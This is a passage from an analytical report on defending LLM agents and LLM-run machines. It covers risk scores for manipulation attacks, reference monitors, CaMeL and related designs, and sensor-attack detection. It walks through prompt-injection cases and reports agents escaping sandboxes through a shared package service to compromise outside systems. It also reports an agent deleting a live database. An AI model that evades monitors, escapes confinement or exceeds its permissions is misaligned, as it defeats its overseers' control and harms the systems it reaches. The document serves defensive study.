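E is the median attack success rate across the models without a defence, and I is the impact of a successful attack. The factor κ measures how much the models differ, by dividing the 75th-percentile success rate by the median. The next two steps are:

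inherent risk = 10 × (raw risk − lowest raw risk) / (highest raw risk − lowest raw risk)

residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − η)

Here η is the share of successful attacks that a defence removes. If a defence cuts the success rate from 40% to 10%, η is 0.75. If the defence makes the attack more successful, η is negative. The table shows five of the seven categories.

| Category | Median attack success | Inherent risk | Median η | Residual risk |
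|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention hijacking: emotional or striking wording changes the answer | 94.4% | 9.64 | 0.02 | 9.41 |
| Cognitive overflow: irrelevant material buries what matters | 93.3% | 10.00 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| Context poisoning: biased statements gradually shift the model's position | 86.7% | 8.91 | 0.08 | 8.23 |
| Source interference: the model adopts a planted falsehood | 55.9% | 5.21 | −0.32 | 6.87 |
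| Identity confusion: role play leads the model to ignore its limits | 21.7% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Identity confusion has an inherent risk of zero even though the attack succeeded 21.7% of the time, because the formula always gives zero to the lowest category, however dangerous it is. Adding an eighth category in which attacks never worked would raise the score for identity confusion to about 2.3 without any change in the attack. The residual score has a worse problem. Because it is a multiple of the inherent risk, it would have been zero even if the defence had stopped nothing, although the defence did work well in these trials.

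The scores also don't reflect differences in harm, because Aydin set the formula's impact term to 1 for every category. A persuasive advertisement and a false instruction to a drone would count equally if they succeeded equally often. The residual score has no term for lost usefulness either, so a defence could improve its score by making the model refuse legitimate work.

Thousands of trials can give a precise success rate for particular prompts on particular models, but they provide only seven examples for predicting how an eighth model will behave. Prompts instructing a model to verify claims were meant to reduce source interference, but their effect across the seven models ranged from no measurable reduction to a 135% increase in errors, which would turn an error rate of 20% into 47%. The residual score of 6.87 uses the median effect, so an operator can't tell from it which result to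 expect.

This variation is the study's most useful finding because it shows that a sensible-looking defence can make some models easier to mislead. An operator should therefore test a defence on the exact model that will use it. Aydin recommends such tests before deployment, with the published figures as starting values.

The trials kept the attacker's effort fixed, and Aydin acknowledges that attackers with more resources might do better. The sessions lasted minutes to hours, so they provide little evidence about slower attacks. A separate study of 151 people found that a three-minute lesson improved their security decisions by 7.87 percentage points. This result supports teaching users to stop and check, but the study didn't test whether the risk scores are accurate.

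Aydin suggests standard deployment for scores below 5 and further protection for scores above 9, but describes these thresholds as illustrations, so operators shouldn't use them as safety limits. The scores may help someone decide which weaknesses to test first on a similar model. They can't predict how often attackers will try, how much damage they will do, or how well a defence will hold up once attackers have studied it.

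A better test would be to publish the scores for a new model and then have independent attackers put the same effort into each category. If the high-scoring categories didn't produce more successful attacks than the low-scoring ones, the scores would have failed. The original 12,180 trials can't test the scores, because Aydin used them to calculate the scores.

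## Which principles of computer security still work when the model cannot be trusted?

Suppose a delivery drone's flight software accepts a new address only from the customer's own account. A neighbour's message saying the customer has moved can still mislead the language model, but the drone won't fly to the new address. Operating systems protect themselves from faulty or hostile programs in much the same way, by limiting what each program can do without trying to work out which ones are dangerous.

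*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model in an agent as an untrusted program. Training a model to resist attacks is still worthwhile, but the system's security shouldn't depend on it. Ordinary software around the model should enforce the security rules.

### Rules outside the model

Someone with authority, such as a user, administrator or developer, sets a security policy that states which actions and flows of information the system allows. A reference monitor checks each action the model requests against this policy before the action happens. The monitor, the policy and the operating system are in the trusted computing base, meaning the parts that must work correctly for the policy to hold, but the model is not.

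In the threat model, the attacker can plant text in web pages, documents, program code and tool output, but is assumed not to have broken into the trusted computing base. The threat model assumes nothing about the LLM, which may be confused, hijacked or pursuing goals of its own. The monitor must also withstand attacks by the LLM itself. If the LLM tries to leak a file and the monitor stops it, the system is still secure. By this standard, an agent that WASP counted as partly hijacked would cause no breach if the monitor blocked the harmful step.

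A second language model would make a poor monitor. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a monitor that is right 99% of the time leaves an attacker the other 1% to exploit. The paper compares such a monitor with a processor feature that can mark an area of memory as data, so that the computer never runs its contents as a program. Few engineers would rely on that feature if it worked only most of the time.

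### Five principles and their origin

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which set out eight principles for designing secure systems. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) write that these principles have been staples of security teaching and practice ever since. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses five principles that partly overlap with the original eight.

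| Principle | What it requires | Example on the delivery drone |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each part has only the permissions its task needs | The model can choose a route but can't read payment details |
| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every request, and no request can go round it | The monitor checks flight commands even when they come through a maintenance tool |
| Tamper resistance | Untrusted parts can't change the trusted computing base | The model can't edit the list of no-fly zones |
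| Secure information flow | Rules continue to apply after a part has gained access to information | A note that a customer is away can affect the delivery time but can't appear in a public update |
| Allowance for human error | The design expects people to misread prompts, write loose rules and make programming mistakes | The supervisor sees the old and new addresses before approving a change |

Least privilege and complete mediation come directly from Saltzer and Schroeder. They also wanted security mechanisms to be easy to use, an idea close to the principle about human error. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, credits Dorothy Denning with the basis for rules on information flow. Denning showed how to sort information into classes and state whether information in one class may flow into another.

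Parisel also identifies a limit of least privilege. An agent that can't read a secret file may still have the authority to approve another agent's request to read it. As in Spera's proof, the danger comes from what the agents can do together.

### Eleven attacks in hindsight

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven attacks on real agents, including SpAIware and the Claude Code leak, and identifies the principles each one violated. The counts below come from the paper's summary table, and one attack can violate several principles.

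| Principle | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | Microsoft 365 Copilot hid private data in a link, which sent the data to the attacker when the user clicked it |
| Least privilege | 6 | Devin, a programming agent, had a testing tool that could expose its whole file system to the internet |
| Complete mediation | 3 | Command-line tools passed a model's output to the terminal without removing hidden control codes |
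| Tamper resistance | 2 | Amp, another programming agent, could edit the file that listed which commands it could run without approval |
| Allowance for human error | 2 | A web page got an agent to run a harmful command with a trick that criminals use on people |

The detailed descriptions list three more violations: least privilege for SpAIware, and both complete mediation and tamper resistance for an attack on Cursor, an AI code editor. The difference doesn't change the overall pattern, but it shows that deciding which principles an attack violates involves some judgement.

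The analysis is also retrospective. It identifies what went wrong in attacks that had already worked, which is easier than writing a policy in advance that would stop the next one. Ten of the eleven attacks come from Johann Rehberger, a co-author of the paper, so the sample isn't representative. Because every attack violated secure information flow, the sample can't show whether that principle separates secure designs from insecure ones.

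Some of the proposed remedies would also be hard to apply. For instance, Devin's testing tool could be limited to a safe range of network ports, but which ports are safe may depend on the task. The eleven cases are good evidence that agents fail in ways security engineers already understand, but weaker evidence that the principles would have prevented the failures without making the agents much less useful.

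### How a monitor stops a private file from leaving

Suppose a payroll manager asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages and send the summary to a colleague, Ana. One message, from a stranger, contains hidden instructions to send the salary file to the stranger's address. The assistant has tools for reading email, reading files and sending email.

Information flow control attaches labels to data and keeps them attached as the data moves. Two labels are enough here: U for untrusted and S for secret. The attack then proceeds as follows:

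1. The assistant retrieves the stranger's message. Software outside the model labels it U because of where it came from, without examining the wording.
2. The model obeys the hidden instructions and asks to open the salary file. The policy allows the manager's assistant to read it, so the monitor agrees. The file carries the label S and a list of permitted readers, which contains only the payroll team.
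3. The model asks to email the file to the stranger.
4. The monitor compares the stranger's address with the list of permitted readers. The address isn't there, so the monitor refuses and records the attempt.

The refusal doesn't depend on anyone noticing the hidden instructions, and rewording them wouldn't change the labels or the list. Applying least privilege more strictly would have stopped the attack at the second step, because summarising email doesn't require the salary file. Complete mediation also matters, because if the monitor checked only emails, the model could still leak the file through a name lookup, as in the attack on Claude Code.

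The monitor also has to label whatever the model writes. Nobody can reliably tell which part of an LLM's input influenced which part of its output, so the safe rule is to combine all the labels:

label(output) = label(message) ∪ label(file) = {U} ∪ {S} = {U, S}

This causes trouble for the legitimate summary, which now carries the label S because the model has read the salary file. The monitor must refuse to send it to Ana unless she is on the payroll team. Even if the model had never opened the file, the summary would carry the label U, and so would the address the model wrote for Ana. After a few steps, everything carries every label and the monitor can no longer distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion.

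### CaMeL: making the plan before reading the email

One solution, proposed by the programmer Simon Willison in 2023, is to split the work between a model that can request actions but never sees untrusted text and a second model that reads untrusted text but has no tools. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea into a system called CaMeL.

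Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how CaMeL works. On the payroll manager's request, it would go through these steps:

1. A planning model receives the manager's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the messages, have them summarised, send the summary to Ana.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. It stores the messages in a variable that the planning model never sees.
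3. A quarantined model reads the messages and returns a summary.
4. The interpreter records that the summary came from the messages and that Ana's address came from the manager.
5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks the tool, the contents, the recipient and their origins against the policy.

The stranger's instructions reach only the quarantined model, which can't open files. The program contains no step that reads the salary file, and an email can't add one. CaMeL therefore protects the control flow, meaning which tools run and in what order.

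Data flow needs separate protection. Suppose the manager had asked the assistant to send the summary to "the person organising Friday's meeting". The quarantined model would have to find the address in the messages, and the stranger could supply a false one. The program would then run as planned but send the summary to the wrong person. A policy can prevent this by forbidding the program to send private data to an address that came from an untrusted message. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts such a policy with an ordinary sandbox, which can allow or block email as a whole but can't distinguish a legitimate email from a plausible one that contains stolen data.

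### How many attacks CaMeL stops, and how many tasks it loses

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) measured the separate effect of the policies by running CaMeL with and without them on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection. There were 16 tasks and nine attacks, and each combination ran three times. Some runs under attack didn't finish, and the table excludes them.

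| CaMeL's policies | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, GPT-5.2 | Successful attacks, MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 1 of 240 | 4 of 382 |
| On | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 | 0 of 357 |

Separating the two models stopped most of the attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that a sensible plan for the task would never use. The policies stopped the few remaining attacks, but almost halved the number of completed tasks. The exact size of that loss is uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks.

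Two of the successful attacks should have been impossible even without the policies. Both involved a request to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could call any tool the file named, so the file's author could choose the actions. The separation protects the system only if the planner doesn't let untrusted data determine which tools the program calls.

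Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on industrial maintenance tasks with the policies off, using five models of varying ability. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data, and the program couldn't add a step if a result showed that one was needed. Stronger models seem to anticipate more of these cases. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight filters.

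CaMeL's benefit for the strongest models is harder to measure. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran 949 attacks on each model in a version of AgentDojo with several agents. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all of them and Fable 5 resisted 98.5%. But these attacks were fixed in advance, and attackers who adapt do much better. CaMeL's main advantage is that its protection of control flow doesn't depend on the wording of an attack.

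### Leaks between the parts

That protection holds only if the interpreter's tracking is complete. Garby and colleagues describe a program that reveals whether a bank balance is above a certain amount. It begins with a public value of "yes" and changes it to "no" if the balance is low. CaMeL labels the value secret only when the program changes it. If the balance is high, the value stays "yes" and keeps its public label, so the program can send an email that reveals the balance is high. Computer scientists have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s.

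Another leak comes from the software that restarts CaMeL after an error. An attacker who learns whether the policy blocked an attempt can infer one bit of a secret, such as whether a digit is even. Leaking one bit is rarely serious, but the tracking does not cover the restarting software, so an attacker who can cause repeated attempts could extract the whole secret.

Links between agents create a larger gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, all protected by CaMeL. A coordinator fetched job applicants' details from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the details to an outsider. The planners of the coordinator and the database agent never received this instruction, but the coordinator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a request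 from its user. The notification agent's planner therefore received the hidden instruction and added the extra email.

They call this boundary laundering and prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can request, it is possible in any system of this kind with more than one agent and a source of untrusted data. To prevent it, they give each message two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving planner can't see. On the benchmark, protecting each agent separately reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and adding the second channel reduced it to zero.

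CaMeL also has no natural way to express a rule about a whole run, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026). Its interpreter checks each tool call when it happens, so "never pay a stranger" is easy to enforce, but "every payment must eventually produce a receipt" is harder because no individual call breaks it.

### Prompt Flow Integrity: asking the user about exceptions

CaMeL's planner has to foresee the whole task. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a planner that works one step at a time. A trusted agent has full access to the user's accounts. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores it in a table and shows the trusted agent only a placeholder, such as "#DATA0".

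The trusted agent can do three things with a placeholder:

- It can pass the placeholder to a tool, and the software then substitutes the real text.
- It can send the text to an untrusted agent with a request for particular details, such as a date and a place. The untrusted agent has limited access to tools and files, and its answer comes back as another placeholder.
- It can ask to read the text as instructions, which requires the user's approval.

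The software also alerts the user before untrusted text enters an action that the untrusted agent couldn't take itself, such as sending an email, or appears in the final answer. The alert shows the text, its source and its intended use. In the payroll example, the manager would see an alert before Ana received the summary, because part of the summary came from a stranger.

The table shows results with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and on a smaller set of tasks involving files and commands.

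| Result | AgentDojo, undefended | AgentDojo, Prompt Flow Integrity | File tasks, undefended | File tasks, Prompt Flow Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 79 of 97 | 60 of 97 | 17 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Tasks completed with no successful attack | 12 of 97 | 60 of 97 | 0 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Tasks with a successful attack | 79 of 97 | 0 of 97 | 19 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Average alerts per task | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.1 |

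In reporting these zeros, Kim, Choi and Lee counted an attack as blocked whenever the user received an alert, since the user could then refuse. They didn't test how often people would refuse. They also report no false alarms, by which they mean that every alert involved untrusted data in a privileged action. Under this definition, an alert about emailing someone a summary of the news isn't a false alarm, even if the news is accurate. A person who sees one or two alerts per task, nearly all for harmless actions, may soon approve them without reading.

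The design increased the running time by 63% on AgentDojo and more than tripled it on the file tasks. The model caused about three-quarters of the additional failures by misusing the placeholders or asking the untrusted agent the wrong question. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

### AgentSandbox: a new agent for each task

AgentSandbox, a design by Zhang and colleagues, puts more emphasis on least privilege. A permanent agent keeps the user's profile and never deals with the outside world. For each task, it creates a temporary agent that receives only the personal details it seems to need and disappears when the task ends. A hijacked temporary agent therefore can't carry hidden instructions into the next task. Other components check each temporary agent's messages to outside services and the answer it returns.

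With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AgentSandbox reduced the average attack success rate from about 44% to 4.3%. When there was no attack, it completed 82% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, a much smaller loss in task completion than in tests of CaMeL's policies or Prompt Flow Integrity. But the experiment used only one style of attack, and much of the protection depends on language models that decide what details a task needs, following prompts that the system refines through experience. In the terms of *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, those models are part of the trusted computing base, so the 4.3% result does not guarantee protection against a different attack.

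### Who writes the rules when every task is different?

A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's purpose changes with each request. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user of GitLab, a site for managing software projects, asks a browsing agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is finished. The right policy would let the agent only open that issue and write in the comment box.

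The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent has to read the discussion and may need to open another issue mentioned there. Starting with a fresh policy and an empty context would be safe, but the agent would lose the information it had gathered. Extending the old policy is riskier, because the agent may already have read hostile text that could influence the new permissions.

Translating ordinary language into rules is also difficult. An administrator can write "don't share sensitive data", but a monitor needs rules that specify which data is sensitive and what counts as sharing. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites a system that uses an LLM to write such rules. It produces about 71% of the necessary ones, so even a monitor that enforced them perfectly would leave the rest unenforced.

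*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as an open problem, but argues that explicit rules are still better than leaving each decision to the model. People can read a rule, test it and see why the monitor refused an action. They can also tighten a policy safely, because removing a permission never allows anything new. This argument is convincing where the limits are clear, as with a list of people who may read a salary file, but less so for a request like "sort out my travel", where even the user may not know in advance what the agent should be allowed to do.

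### When an agent needs instructions from strangers

Some useful tasks require an agent to follow text that the user hasn't seen, such as a tool's manual or a web page's steps for renewing a permit. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) acknowledges that a design with two separate models can't perform a task if the necessary steps appear only in untrusted data. The planning model would have to read that data, which would end the separation.

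Web browsers have a similar problem, since nearly every page contains programs written by strangers. Browsers run those programs but restrict what they can access. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends doing the same for new instructions, but notes two obstacles. A browser can identify the site a program came from, whereas an agent often can't tell who wrote a sentence. Browsers can also reliably isolate a program, and nothing comparable exists inside an LLM.

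A system can also endorse a piece of untrusted data, which means deliberately treating it as trusted for one purpose. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, whose planner decides what to endorse before it reads any untrusted data. Randori tracks labels throughout, including during retries, and a computer-checked proof shows that secrets can't reach public outputs, even if the planner endorses untrusted data. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of the 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

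No attacks succeeded against the two models tested without endorsement, but each model completed five or six fewer runs. Endorsement recovers some of the lost usefulness at a small, measurable risk. That risk would grow if a planner endorsed too much, because the proof doesn't cover whether an endorsed instruction deserves trust.

### People who approve too much

Both difficulties leave decisions to people. Wang and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because a request often omits information that only the user has, such as which files are confidential. A better model can't recover that information, and a second LLM that judges the first may be vulnerable to the same injection.

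Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent products and 59 research papers. Fifteen of the products ask users to approve individual actions, 16 let them limit the files or services an agent can reach, and 14 let them write rules. None lets users label data as trusted or untrusted, although eight of the papers propose this. Wang and colleagues take the products' choices as evidence that human control works better in practice, but they didn't measure how many attacks these features stopped. Companies may prefer approval prompts because they are cheap to build, or because they make the user responsible for mistakes.

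The same survey describes how badly approval can work. One request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of approval prompts. Users can avoid the prompts by choosing "always allow", but this widens the agent's permissions, and only two of the products offer any way to narrow them again. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to permissions too broad for the task.

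The proposed solution is to prompt users for confirmation less often and at better moments. The research system RTBAS prompts the user only when it can't establish that an action is safe. In controlled tests it stopped every targeted attack and lost only 2% of usefulness, but no product in the survey uses it. A system could also look for ambiguities before it starts and resolve them while the user is still thinking about the task.

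### Can a capable agent get past the monitor?

A strong enough model might find a flaw in the software that confines it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which this happened without any outside attacker. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some safeguards turned off, agents ran in separate sandboxes with restricted internet access, but all of them could reach a shared service for downloading software packages. They used it to exchange messages and send requests to the wider internet. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

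The paper attributes the incident to a failure to apply the principles fully. The package service could contact the internet on the agents' behalf, so mediation was incomplete. It also let supposedly isolated agents leave data for one another, which broke the rules on information flow. This explanation is plausible, but it has the same weakness as the analysis of the eleven attacks, because any escape will look afterwards like a gap in mediation. The incident does show that a trusted computing base includes every shared service an agent can reach. A large package service is much harder to check thoroughly than a small monitor.

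### An allowed action based on a false belief

The two attacks that succeeded against Randori were repetitions of the same case. The user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The user had authorised a payment, the plan included one, and the details came from the file the user had named, so a monitor could have stopped the attack only by refusing every payment based on a file. The CaMeL paper describes a similar case and places it outside its threat model. Garby and colleagues call such cases the semantic limit of defences based on information flow.

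The same thing can happen to the drone. Its planner might write, "If the customer has moved, deliver to the new address. Otherwise, deliver to number 12." The neighbour's message can't add a step to this plan, but it can determine which delivery the drone makes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. It doesn't violate CaMeL's control-flow protection, because the planner included both deliveries in the plan in advance.

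The delivery company can solve this problem by accepting address changes only from the customer's account, but it can't write a similar rule for whether a lawn is empty or a roof is strong enough to land on. The drone has to judge those things from evidence, and a label records where the evidence came from, not whether it is true. Nor would a reference monitor have prevented the error when a true but irrelevant note led GPT-5.6 Luna to call a vulnerable function safe, because the model only read the evidence and gave a verdict, which it was allowed to do.

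## How far can methods from control engineering protect machines run by LLMs?

Every automatic machine acts on readings that may be wrong, so control engineers had to deal with this problem long before LLMs ran machines. They check readings against predictions and against each other, and limit what the machine can do if the checks fail.

### Predicting the next reading

Lanotte, Merro and colleagues (2016), in *A Formal Approach to Cyber-Physical Attacks*, give the standard equations for a machine under automatic control:

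x₍k+1₎ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ

yₖ = Cxₖ + eₖ

Here x is the machine's true state at step k, such as its height and speed, u is the command, and y is what the sensors report. A and B describe how the state and the command produce the next state, and C describes what the sensors measure. Disturbances, such as wind, enter as w, and sensor errors enter as e. The controller has no access to x and must work from y. An attack on a sensor replaces y with a false value, and an attack on an actuator, such as a motor or valve, replaces u.

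Engineers usually know A, B and C fairly well, so software can predict the next reading. The difference between the measured and predicted values is the residual, and a large residual raises an alarm. If a drone hovering at 30 metres receives a command to climb 0.1 metres, the software predicts a reading of 30.1. A reading of 30.0 leaves a residual of −0.1, which is ordinary noise, but a reading of 12 leaves −18.1, which would set off any alarm with a reasonable threshold.

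Twelve metres is a normal height for a delivery drone, so a check that only compared each reading with its normal range would accept it. Tadj (2026), in *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production*, compared this kind of check with a residual detector on data from an industrial test facility. The residual detector found 32 of 34 attacks, with about one false alarm every four days, while the range check found 21.

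Tadj also simulated a factory that makes perishable goods, monitored by an inventory count, an energy meter and a spoilage index. When the attacker made the energy meter read too low, the controller used too much energy, and a penalty for missing the factory's targets rose by 71%. The detector caught this in 89% of runs, typically within about 20 minutes. The software then ignored the meter and recalculated the factory's state without the false readings, which cut the rise in the penalty to 9%. With noisier sensors that reported a quarter as often, the detector caught the same attack in only 10% of runs.

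### Attacks that stay below the alarm

A stealthy attack causes harm while keeping the residual too small to raise an alarm. Suppose the drone's altimeter reports ten times a second and an attacker inflates the first reading by one centimetre, the second by two, and so on. The controller lowers the drone to correct the apparent upward drift. Each residual is about a centimetre, but after a minute the drone is six metres too low.

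Detectors with a memory make this harder. A common one, called CUSUM, keeps a running total:

gₖ = max(0, gₖ₋₁ + zₖ − 0.5)

Here z is the residual divided by its normal spread, and a second total tracks residuals in the other direction. In one of Tadj's tests, the alarm went off when either total passed 8.5. If z stays at 1.5, the total grows by 1 with each reading and triggers the alarm at the ninth, whereas a z that stays at 0.4 never triggers it.

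An attacker can exploit that allowance. In the simulated factory, the largest constant error that the detector caught in no more than 5% of runs raised the penalty by 19%. An attacker who knew the detector's exact state kept the total just below the threshold and raised the penalty by 121%, compared with 71% for the cruder attack. That attacker needs information from inside the controller, so 121% is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

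Lowering the threshold would catch more attacks but also cause more false alarms. Even a detector with a sensitive residual will miss attacks if its threshold is too high. *Distributed H−/H∞ Attack Detection for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Platoons* describes a test in which one detector's residual responded more strongly to a brief stealthy attack than another's did, but the first detector flagged none of the attacked readings. The second had a lower threshold and flagged 79.2% of them.

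### Outvoting false sensors

A machine can limit the effect of false readings by measuring the same thing with several sensors and taking the median, the middle value when the readings are in order. Suppose a drone has five altimeters, and an attacker makes two of them report 12 metres while the others correctly report 29.9, 30.0 and 30.1. The average is 22.8 metres, which is more than seven metres too low, but the median is 29.9. Whatever the two false altimeters report, the median stays within the range of the three correct readings. An attacker who controls three of the five altimeters can set the median to any value.

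The method therefore depends on how many sensors one attacker can reach. In the factory with noisy sensors, an attacker who knew the detector's state raised the penalty by 93%. A second energy meter on an independent network path limited the increase to about 15%. When both meters used the path the attacker had compromised, the second one made the damage worse, presumably because the software gave more weight to two meters that agreed. With only two sensors, a disagreement also doesn't reveal which one is false, so Tadj's defence drops both.

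Sensors of different kinds are harder to fool at the same time. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other machines with bodies, gives the example of a camera that suggests a sudden change of speed when the motion sensors record no acceleration.

Prediction and voting may both miss a deceptive sign like those in the CHAI experiments, because the camera readings are accurate. The sign stays where it is as the drone approaches, so each picture matches what the software would predict from the last one, and extra cameras would record the same sign.

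### Limits on movement

Limits on a drone's movement can prevent some of the harm even if the deception goes undetected. The flight controller can enforce a maximum speed or keep the drone out of a no-fly zone, regardless of what caused the model to output a command that would break these limits.

One mathematical tool for this is the control barrier function. Let h be the drone's distance from a wall minus the smallest distance allowed. A simple version of the rule is

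h₍k+1₎ ≥ (1 − γ)hₖ

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If the drone must stay 2 metres away and is now 10 metres away, h is 8. With γ = 0.1, the drone can move at most 0.8 metres closer in the next step. At 3 metres from the wall, it can move only 0.1 metres closer. Software adjusts the model's command as little as it can to satisfy the rule, so the drone slows down smoothly as it approaches the wall.

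Run-time assurance replaces the controller altogether when necessary. A complex controller, which could include an LLM, normally flies the drone. A monitor checks for danger and can hand control to a much simpler program that only brakes and hovers. Engineers can verify this program thoroughly because it does so little. The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture.

The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still prevent the accident. A drone flying at 10 metres per second that can slow by 5 metres per second every second needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If the handover takes 0.2 seconds, the drone covers another 2 metres, so the monitor must act at least 12 metres from a wall. A heavy parcel or a tailwind would increase that distance. A false distance reading could delay the handover, so the monitor needs residual checks and independent sensors.

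These limits protect against collisions but don't ensure that the drone does the right job. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, describe a robot ordered to take a package to Room 101. It sees a sign giving Room 103 as the new destination and goes there, slowly and without hitting anything. They propose two separate gates, one for physical safety and one that compares each action with a mission signed by the operator. The planner can still use text from the camera, but that text can't change the destination.

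In 240 trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, the planners followed an attacker's change to the mission 109 times, and the second gate rejected the resulting action every time. The gate applies a fixed rule that compares two destinations, so it should have a perfect record. How often the planners followed the attacker is more informative. The trials were preliminary and didn't use a robot or a full simulator. If Room 101 really is closed, the gate will also reject the sensible alternative until someone with authority signs a new mission.

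Even when a mission is signed, a movement can become unsafe after it starts, since a person may walk into the machine's path. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (2026) describes a design for excavators that ties permission to one exact movement and keeps checking while the machine carries it out.

### Should an LLM control motors directly?

Feng and colleagues advise that "the LLM should not directly control actuators". Instead, the LLM should propose goals or plans, which independent programs check before anything moves. The advice suits the delivery drone, whose model writes a plan in words while the flight controller runs the motors.

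Control engineering methods are harder to apply to vision-language-action models, which turn pictures and instructions directly into movements. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that these models blur the boundaries between reasoning, planning motion and carrying it out. A separate program can still limit the speed and force of each movement, but without a written plan to read, it may be unable to tell whether an arm is reaching for the right box.

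Keeping the LLM away from the motors also achieves little if the checks approve almost anything. The Blindfold attacks combined movements that a robot's built-in limits allowed into harmful sequences. A model that chooses where the drone goes has most of the control that matters to the customer, even if it never sets a motor speed. The advice is a sensible minimum, but *From bits to atoms* is a survey and doesn't measure how much harm the separation prevents.

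Manufacturers are preparing to give agents more control. Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, is trying out a provisional standard for AI agents that operate physical equipment. The standard is in a limited research preview with Anthropic.

### A zero-trust policy for robot arms

Ranathunga, Fernando and Rea (2026), in *When Agents Control Robots*, studied one of the company's arms, the UR3e, under the control of four LLM agents. They propose a "zero trust" policy, in which software checks every request, including those from other parts of the same system. The checks are stricter for actions that could do more harm.

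| Tier | Possible effect | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None in the physical world | Allow and record |
| 1 | Fully reversible | Allow and record |
| 2 | Reversible with effort, or minor risk | Allow if the agent's trust score is high enough, otherwise ask a person |
| 3 | Damage to equipment or minor harm | Ask a person, and refuse if nobody answers in time |
| 4 | Serious injury or damage to infrastructure | Refuse without prior dual authorisation |

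For each action, the software assigns one tier to the tool, one to the requested settings and one to the surroundings, then gives the action the highest of the three. Moving the arm may be tier 1 in an empty room and tier 3 when someone is standing beside it.

To test whether the models would adjust to danger without such a policy, Ranathunga and colleagues gave them the same instruction, to sweep the arm from left to right, in three situations. They ran each situation ten times with each of two models, producing 60 records, or traces. The table shows the average speed in radians per second.

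| Hazard described in the prompt | Gemma 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Fragile glass below the arm's path | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| A person half a metre from the base | 0.50 | 0.21 |

Gemma ignored the hazards. Claude slowed down, but more for the glass than for the person. Ranathunga and colleagues count this as the wrong order, which is debatable because the glass was directly below the arm's path. A more worrying result is that Claude's speed with a person nearby ranged from 0.15 to 0.30 across identical runs, so an attacker who could repeat a command might eventually get a fast movement.

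The prompt described each hazard in a sentence, so the models didn't have to recognise it in a picture, and nobody attacked the models. The experiment is good evidence that a model shouldn't choose a safe speed by itself, but a fixed speed limit would also solve that problem. Ranathunga and colleagues haven't yet built the software to enforce their policy, and they base their claim that it covers five classes of attack on analysis alone.

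Because the highest tier applies, an attacker who hides a person from the camera can't lower an action's tier below the one set by its tool and settings. But making the system detect a person who isn't there can raise the tier to 3, and the arm will then wait for approval that may never come.

### What governments advise

Official advice is cautious about giving LLMs this kind of control. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as dams and factories. The guidance states that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there.

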